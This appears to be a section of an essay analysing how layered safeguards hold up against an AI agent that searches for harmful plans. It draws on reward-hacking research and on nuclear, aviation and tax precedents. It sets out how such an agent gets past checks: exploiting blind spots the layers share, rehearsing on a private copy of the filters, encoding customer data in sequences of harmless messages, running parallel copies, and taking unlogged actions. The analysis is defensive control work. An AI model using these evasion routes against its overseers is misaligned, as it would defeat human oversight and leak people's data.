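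*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a system against every reward function that correlates sufficiently with the true one, instead of against a few trained reward models. This protects against errors that all the trained models share, provided those errors lie within the chosen set. The designer still has to decide how strong a correlation to assume, and the protection doesn't apply if the true reward correlates less than that with the measured one.

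Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much of a panel's error survives when a system chooses the best of K answers by the average score. If each of J judges has an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the average of their scores has an error with variance

v = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, five judges reduce the variance to 0.6, and adding more cannot reduce it below 0.5. The same limit applied to the votes of correlated judges. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

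They then showed that, apart from any error that is the same for every answer to a question, the winning answer's score exceeds its real quality by at most

√(2v × log K)

on average. With v = 0.6, this is 2.4 for 100 answers and 4.1 for a million. Searching 10,000 times as hard less than doubles the bound, which is much better for the defender than a joint gap that a searcher is certain to find.

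The bound requires large errors to be at least as rare as under a bell curve, and a shared blind spot can violate that requirement. Suppose all the judges overrate one answer in 10,000 by ten points and judge every other answer correctly. The variance of their error is only 0.01, so the formula gives an error of about 0.5 for a million answers. But a million answers will include about 100 overrated ones, and the winner's error may be ten points. Afrin and Shihab warn that measuring the variance doesn't show that the requirement is met.

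They also proved that judges' scores can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If five judges give a poor answer 8 out of 10, their scores are identical to those of five accurate judges scoring an answer worth 8. Because disagreement reveals only the errors that differ between judges, a company that refers cases to a person when its layers disagree will miss harmful plans that every layer allows. It needs an outside measure of harm to find them.

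Afrin and Shihab compared all 31 panels that can be formed from five judges in a test on school mathematics problems, where the correct answers provided such a measure. Each panel chose from up to 32 answers to each problem, written by a small language model. At least one of these answers was correct for 44 of the 120 problems. With all five judges, the lowest-score rule picked a correct answer for 13 problems and the average did so for 12. The best single judge did so for nine. The differences between the rules were too small to be reliable. Across all the panels, five judges did modestly better than one, and their scores exaggerated quality less.

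The language model was weak, solving only 3 per cent of the problems per attempt, and 32 answers is a short search, so the result is only limited evidence about a capable agent. Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn their theory into a guarantee for this task, using 80 pairs of answers to estimate the panel's error. The guarantee was valid but too loose to rule anything out. They calculate that a useful estimate would need about 100,000 pairs.

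## Kinds of layer that still hold against a searcher

Adding another layer of the usual kind mostly stops plans that a searcher can replace. Other measures make the search itself harder by shrinking the blind spot the layers share, reducing the number of plans the searcher can compare, or limiting what it learns from a refusal. All of these measures have drawbacks, and each fails under conditions that a company can often foresee.

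### Alarms that end the search

Suppose each refusal ends the search with probability a, because somebody notices it and shuts the agent down. The agent's first plan passes with probability G. If the plan fails, the agent gets another try with probability 1 − a and is then back where it started. Its overall chance of success, S, therefore satisfies

S = G + (1 − G)(1 − a)S

When G is small, this gives

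S ≈ G/(G + a)

With G = 0.00001 and a = 0.5, the agent succeeds one time in 50,000. It could compare a million plans if refusals had no consequences, but the alarm limits it to about two attempts on average. Even an alarm that ends the search after only one refusal in 100 keeps the agent's chance of success down to about one in 1,000.

The alarm makes a shared blind spot harder to find, though no smaller. If one harmful plan in 10,000 lies in the blind spot, G rises to 0.00011 and the agent succeeds one time in 4,500. The alarm also helps when error messages let the agent defeat the layers one at a time. If each layer has a miss rate m of 0.1, the agent's chance of getting past any one of them before a refusal ends the search is m/(m + a(1 − m)), or 18 per cent. Its chance of getting past all five is about one in 5,000. Without the alarm, it would succeed after about 50 tries.

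All this assumes that the agent has to try its plans on the real stack. If it has a copy of the mail filter, or can read the filter's settings, it can test its plans privately and submit only one that works. The value of a then makes no difference. An alarm can also fail when many copies of the agent search separately. With 50,000 copies, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, unless the company stops every copy when any one is refused.

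The main drawback is interrupted work. If an agent takes 100 legitimate actions a day and the layers wrongly refuse one of them, an alarm with a = 0.5 shuts the agent down once every two days on average. The people who answer the alarm will soon expect it to be false.

Something similar seems to have happened at Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, where three protesters broke in on 28 July 2012 and splashed blood on a building that stores bomb-grade uranium. According to the local news site Oak Ridge Today, the security system had cost $150 million, but a critical camera had been out of order for about six months. When the protesters hammered on the building's walls, guards took them for maintenance workers. The Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General found "troubling displays of ineptitude in responding to alarms" in its report *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National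 Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012). The value of *a* depends on what people do after a refusal, and a company can't determine it by inspecting the equipment.

### A layer that may have no holes

An ordinary layer misses some harmful plans, and a searcher looks for one that it misses. A layer that blocked every harmful plan would leave the searcher nothing to find. Nobody can be certain that a layer blocks them all, but engineers can sometimes estimate the probability that it does.

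Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out what such a probability is worth. The idea arose from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, which has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main one runs on about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody thought they could plausibly claim it had no faults. The requirement was that it fail at most once in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needs to be shut down). The second system is hard-wired and much simpler, so one might reasonably claim that its design has no faults.

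Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that B has any fault. The argument takes three steps:

1. The reactor is in danger only if both systems fail. B can fail only if it has a fault.
2. Assume the worst, that a faulty B fails every time A does.
3. Whether B has a fault is a fixed fact about B, the same for every demand. So if p_A and p_B are known, learning that B is faulty says nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand.

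It follows that

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

This looks like the product rule but requires much weaker assumptions. Two ordinary layers tend to fail together because some plans are hard for both to stop. That can't happen here, because p_B is the same for every plan.

People's estimates of p_A and p_B may still be linked. If A fails in testing, for example, assessors may suspect that its designers misunderstood the requirements, and that B's designers did too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for causes common to both systems, and assume that both fail if such a cause exists:

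P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

They suggest cautious values of one in 100,000 for C, one in 1,000 for p_A and one in 100 for p_B, which give a total of about two in 100,000, half of it from C. British nuclear regulators recommend that nobody claim a common-cause probability below one in 100,000, so C can limit the whole claim no matter how good the two systems are.

Littlewood and Rushby derived this bound for random demands. A searcher breaks the assumption behind p_A, because it looks for plans that A misses and submits only those. In the worst case p_A rises to 1. But p_B stays where it was, since no amount of searching can put a fault into B. The bound becomes

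P(searcher succeeds) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_B

or about one in 100 with the same figures. A layer that misses one harmful plan in 100 sounds equally good but is nearly worthless on its own, because a searcher that compares 1,000 plans can expect ten to pass. If the one in 100 is the chance that the layer has any hole, a searcher that compares a billion plans is no better off than one that compares a thousand.

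Stacking can also multiply protection here. If the company has two such layers against the same harm, and a fault in one doesn't make a fault in the other more likely, the searcher's chance is at most one in 10,000 plus C.

Few layers qualify as possibly perfect. A single failure in the final tests disproves perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby say the whole system must then be replaced. An AI model that reads logs will have failed some test already, so its p_B, the probability that it is imperfect, is 1. For simple software with strong evidence behind it, such as a mathematical proof that the program does what its specification requires, they consider values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible. They also admit that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues,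 considers a "quasi-perfect" system, which almost never fails. Such a system may be as good as a perfect one against accidents, but one rare hole may be enough for a searcher.

Proof can rule out enforcement misses but not coverage gaps, a further limit that matters more for prohibitions than for reactors. Even if the company correctly proved that its file server never opens a file marked "confidential", the agent would still open the old, unmarked copy of the customer list, and the records would be lost.

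Littlewood and Rushby describe an example of this. In February 2005, two engines stopped on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London because they had run out of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the system used whichever it rated healthier. The one it chose was producing correct commands but could not transmit them. A separate device measured the low fuel level, but the warning computer was designed to ignore this reading unless both control computers had failed. The mistake was in how the requirements defined a healthy computer.

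They conclude that a simple monitor should check the property people care about, such as fuel in the right tanks, rather than whether each component follows its own instructions. For the company, this might mean keeping customer records on a machine whose only outgoing connection is a small program that passes delivery addresses in a fixed format. The program would stop payment histories from leaving by email, web upload, calendar invitation or a route nobody has thought of, although a person could still photograph the screen.

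A second system that can stop everything can also do so by mistake. Littlewood and Rushby include these false shutdowns in their calculation of risk and note that they can happen at any time during normal operation, whereas real need for a shutdown is rare. Similarly, a new layer of prohibition helps only on the rare occasions when someone attempts a harmful plan, but it can obstruct every ordinary plan.

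### Permission lists

A permission list blocks every action it doesn't include, even those its author never imagined, whereas a prohibition lets unimagined actions through. A permission list can shrink both the blind spot that the layers share and the set of plans open to a searcher at once.

Suppose the company lets the agent send any of 12 fixed messages to any of 40 contacts, and do nothing else that reaches the outside world. A person could review all 480 possible actions in a morning. If none is harmful, a searcher won't find a harmful one however long it searches. The program that checks whether an action is on the list can also be very simple, so it is a good candidate for a layer without holes.

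The company has to check combinations too. There are about 110 million ways to send three such messages in a row. A contact who has agreed on a code with the agent could learn a customer's 16-digit account number from a sequence of 15 harmless messages, because 12 choices for each message allow 12¹⁵ sequences, more than the 10¹⁶ possible account numbers. Limiting the number of messages would slow this down but not prevent it.

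Most lists of allowed actions also contain an entry that is far broader than it looks. If the agent may add a sentence to each message, the 480 actions become too many to count. Permission to run a program or open a web page can have the same effect. In each case the company has to check the content of what it has allowed, usually against another prohibition, and the searcher can look for gaps again.

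The work itself creates pressure to add such entries. A list suits a task that people can describe completely in advance, such as issuing delivery slots, but companies often use AI agents because they can't do that. If a job takes 50 steps and the list covers each step with an independent probability of 99 per cent, only 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent, of jobs will finish without a request for permission. Somebody has to answer the requests from the other jobs, and the easiest way to do so is to make the list longer.

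### Rules about purpose

Tax authorities have faced skilled searchers for a century. They can't use permission lists because nobody could list all legitimate business, so they have added rules about a transaction's purpose. In the United States, courts developed the economic-substance doctrine, partly from the reasoning that defeated Evelyn Gregory, and Congress wrote it into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its effect on income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose apart from that effect.

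Canada, Britain and many other countries have a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the authorities cancel a tax advantage even if the taxpayer obeyed every specific rule. Canada adopted its rule in 1988. Under an amendment that took effect in 2024, it applies if a transaction produced a tax benefit, obtaining that benefit was one of the transaction's main purposes, and the result abuses the provisions the taxpayer relied on.

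Such rules can close gaps that all the specific provisions share, because they don't describe a route. A scheme with no purpose except to save tax fails the test even if nobody has seen one like it. The company could write a similar rule against giving outsiders any customer data they don't need for the order at hand, which would cover the calendar invitation even though it doesn't mention calendars.

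The drawback of a general rule is that it is hard to predict how courts will apply it. On one day in October 2005, the Supreme Court of Canada decided two cases under the general rule. It let a bank keep its deductions from buying trailers and leasing them back to the seller, but refused deductions to investors who had bought into the losses of an insolvent lender. Both schemes had skilled advisers. American courts disagreed for years about whether a transaction had to pass both economic-substance tests or only one, until Congress required both. Congress still left the courts to decide when the doctrine applies.

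Uncertainty hampers searchers as well as honest taxpayers. An adviser can privately check a scheme against a detailed rule, but he can only guess how a court will judge its purpose, so he will approve some plans that fail. That risk deters him only if failure is expensive, so American law adds a penalty of 20 per cent of the unpaid tax, or 40 per cent if the taxpayer did not disclose the relevant facts.

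Britain chose a narrower rule in 2013 to protect ordinary tax planning. It applies only to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action, and the tax authority must seek an independent panel's opinion before using it. These limits give honest taxpayers more certainty but leave more room for searchers to find arrangements the rule doesn't cover.

Somebody has to apply a purpose-based rule, and for an AI agent they have to do it in seconds. Tax courts may examine a scheme years later and recover the money, but the company can't recover customer records once they have leaked. If it uses an AI judge that misses a tenth of harmful plans, it has replaced gaps in what the rules cover with failures to enforce them. An agent that can rehearse against a similar judge will find those failures too, perhaps by learning which business reasons the judge accepts.

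### Secret checks and limits on search

The company can publish its bans and keep the details of enforcement secret, or change them between attempts. Suppose it has 20 checks and draws five at random for each plan. A plan that would get past ten of the checks has only a 1.6 per cent chance of passing a random five, whereas an agent that knew five fixed checks could prepare a plan to pass them. As the theorems on freshly drawn tests suggest, the agent shouldn't be able to reuse what it learned from the last attempt. The company needs 20 checks instead of five, though, and random draws don't help against a plan that all 20 miss. The details can also leak. When federal inspectors prepared to test the guards at Y-12 after the break-in, one of them found a copy of the next day's test in a guard official's patrol vehicle, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General. The inspectors had to suspend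 testing and rewrite the test.

If the company controls the agent, it can also limit how many plans the agent compares, or how strongly it favours the best. The quantilizer's bound and the simpler bound for the best of n proposals both hold whatever the layers miss. But the agent's plans will be worse. If the quality of proposals follows a bell curve, the best of a million averages 4.9 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 100 averages 2.5, so an agent held to 100 proposals gets about half the improvement it would get from a million. The limit fails if the agent can pass the search to another program without one, and the company can't impose a limit on outsiders.

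### The remedies compared

Suppose each of the company's five layers misses a tenth of harmful plans, in addition to a shared blind spot of one plan in 10,000. The agent can compare a million plans drawn at random. The table shows its chance of getting a harmful plan through after each change.

| Change | What it affects | Agent's chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | almost certain |
| Three more layers of the same quality | joint gap outside the blind spot | almost certain |
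| Five checks drawn afresh from 20 with the same blind spot | feedback | almost certain |
| Purpose-based rule whose judge misses a tenth of all plans | blind spot | almost certain |
| Limit of 100 plans | number compared | 1 in 90 |
| Layer with a 1 per cent chance of having any hole | joint gap and blind spot | at most 1 in 100 |
| Alarm with a = 0.5, no private rehearsal | number compared | 1 in 4,500 |
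| Permission list with no harmful action or combination | the set of plans to search | none |

The purpose-based rule would not stop the agent by itself, because it leaves about 11 of the million plans and the agent needs only one. Together with the alarm, it cuts the agent's chance of success to about one in 45,000, a tenth of its chance against the alarm alone. If the alarm is instead paired with the layer that may have no holes, the agent succeeds only if that layer does have holes and the alarm fails to end the search in time. The chance of both is about one in 450,000 if the two failures are unrelated.

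The order changes if an agent can privately test its plans on a copy of the stack. Such an agent defeats the alarm, with or without the purpose-based rule. The permission list and the layer without holes still protect against it, because they don't depend on the agent's ignorance. But the 1 per cent and the harmless list are also the hardest entries in the table to achieve, and assuming them gives a company no protection.

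### When another layer makes things worse

An extra layer may reduce security as well as obstruct work. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people called for more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make a site less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints long passages of his argument, in which he describes three ways this can happen.

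An added component can fail in a way that disables the others. Sagan's example is an aircraft engine that explodes or catches fire, and he supposes that 40 per cent of engine failures destroy all the other engines. If each engine fails on one flight in 100, and the aircraft can fly on any engine that still works, the chance of a crash is 1 per cent with one engine, 0.8 per cent with two, 1.2 per cent with three and 1.6 per cent with four. Sagan reports that Boeing used this sort of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines.

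An insider who helps the attackers is the equivalent, for guards, of the exploding engine. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded facilities outside the nuclear industry. A safeguard with access to customer records carries a similar risk.

Sagan's second mechanism is shirking, where people take less care because they expect others to be careful. He points out that engineers tend to overlook this because a machine part works the same way whether or not it has a backup. So does a software filter, but the employee who reviews the agent's plans knows that they have already passed four layers, and may check them less carefully as a result.

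The third is that people take more risks when they feel protected. Sagan's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after its launch in January 1986. A joint in its booster rocket had two rubber seals, so that the second would hold if the first leaked. The night before the launch, engineers worried that cold would stiffen the first seal. Four managers at the manufacturer favoured a delay but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second seal, which the cold also affected. Others explain the decision by pressure to launch on time, or by an engineering culture that had come to accept known defects, so the case doesn't prove Sagan's point.

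The mechanism is still plausible for AI agents. If a sixth layer cuts the risk of each task tenfold and the company responds by giving the agent ten times as many tasks, the total risk is unchanged. But if the harmful plans lie in a blind spot that the sixth layer shares with the other five, the risk of each task stays the same, and the extra tasks make the total risk ten times as high.

How strong these effects are is another matter. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, noted that Sagan had assumed their strength because nobody had published data. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard stops an attack 75 per cent of the time, and each guard added takes 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness. Bunn instead let each new guard reduce the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current value, or by 5 per cent. If the guards otherwise act independently,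 these assumptions give very different results:

| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each loses 15 per cent | Each loses 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn thought the collapse at six guards was implausible, since many sites employ far more. He also described ways that more guards can improve security. Guards who expect to win are more likely to stand and fight, and a larger force has enough people for a two-person rule, under which nobody handles critical equipment alone. A traitor who would be a serious problem among five guards may not be one among 20. But Bunn also named a danger that Sagan had not mentioned, that the quality of the guards can suffer when a site expands its force in a hurry. Interviews at American nuclear plants after 2001 suggested that some had overworked their guards and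 relaxed background checks.

A simulation can't settle the dispute, because it has to assume the strengths too. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, modelled managers who keep hiring guards until security seems adequate, while their capacity to supervise the guards stays the same. Security first improved, then fell as more infiltrators got in. Shirking made the decline worse, but added risk-taking alone did not cause one. In a panel discussion published by CISAC (2017), a security research centre at Stanford, Sagan recalled that his exchange with Bunn had shown them both how little good empirical work existed on insider threats.

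Experience in aviation is mixed but strongly supports redundancy against design faults. Littlewood and Rushby report that Airbus flight-control systems with diverse software have flown for a very long time with apparently no critical failure where the diversity was in use. Faulty software did cause an A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in 2008, but that part of the software had no diverse backup.

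*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) collects cases in which confidence in the layers weakened the response to an alarm. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean. The crew restarted them, but the industry had considered such a failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In 1989 an exploding engine on a DC-10 cut all three of its hydraulic systems, a failure pilots had not been trained for.

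Downer also points out that redundant parts need something to manage them, and that this manager often can't have a backup, because the backup would need a manager too. The company's five layers depend on whatever passes the agent's actions to them, and every layer the company adds makes that part more complicated. If the agent finds an action that never reaches the layers, such as a command the logging software doesn't record, all five may fail at once.

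Neither the Airbus record nor these accidents involved anyone looking for holes, so they don't show how well an added layer works against a searcher. Bunn proposed measuring this by using the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage with harmless weapons to compare guard forces of different sizes. A company could likewise have a team, or another AI agent, search for a way past five layers and then past six, and see whether the sixth makes any difference. Bunn cautioned that defenders know when a mock attack is taking place and may be more alert than on an ordinary night, and the same caution applies to the company's test.
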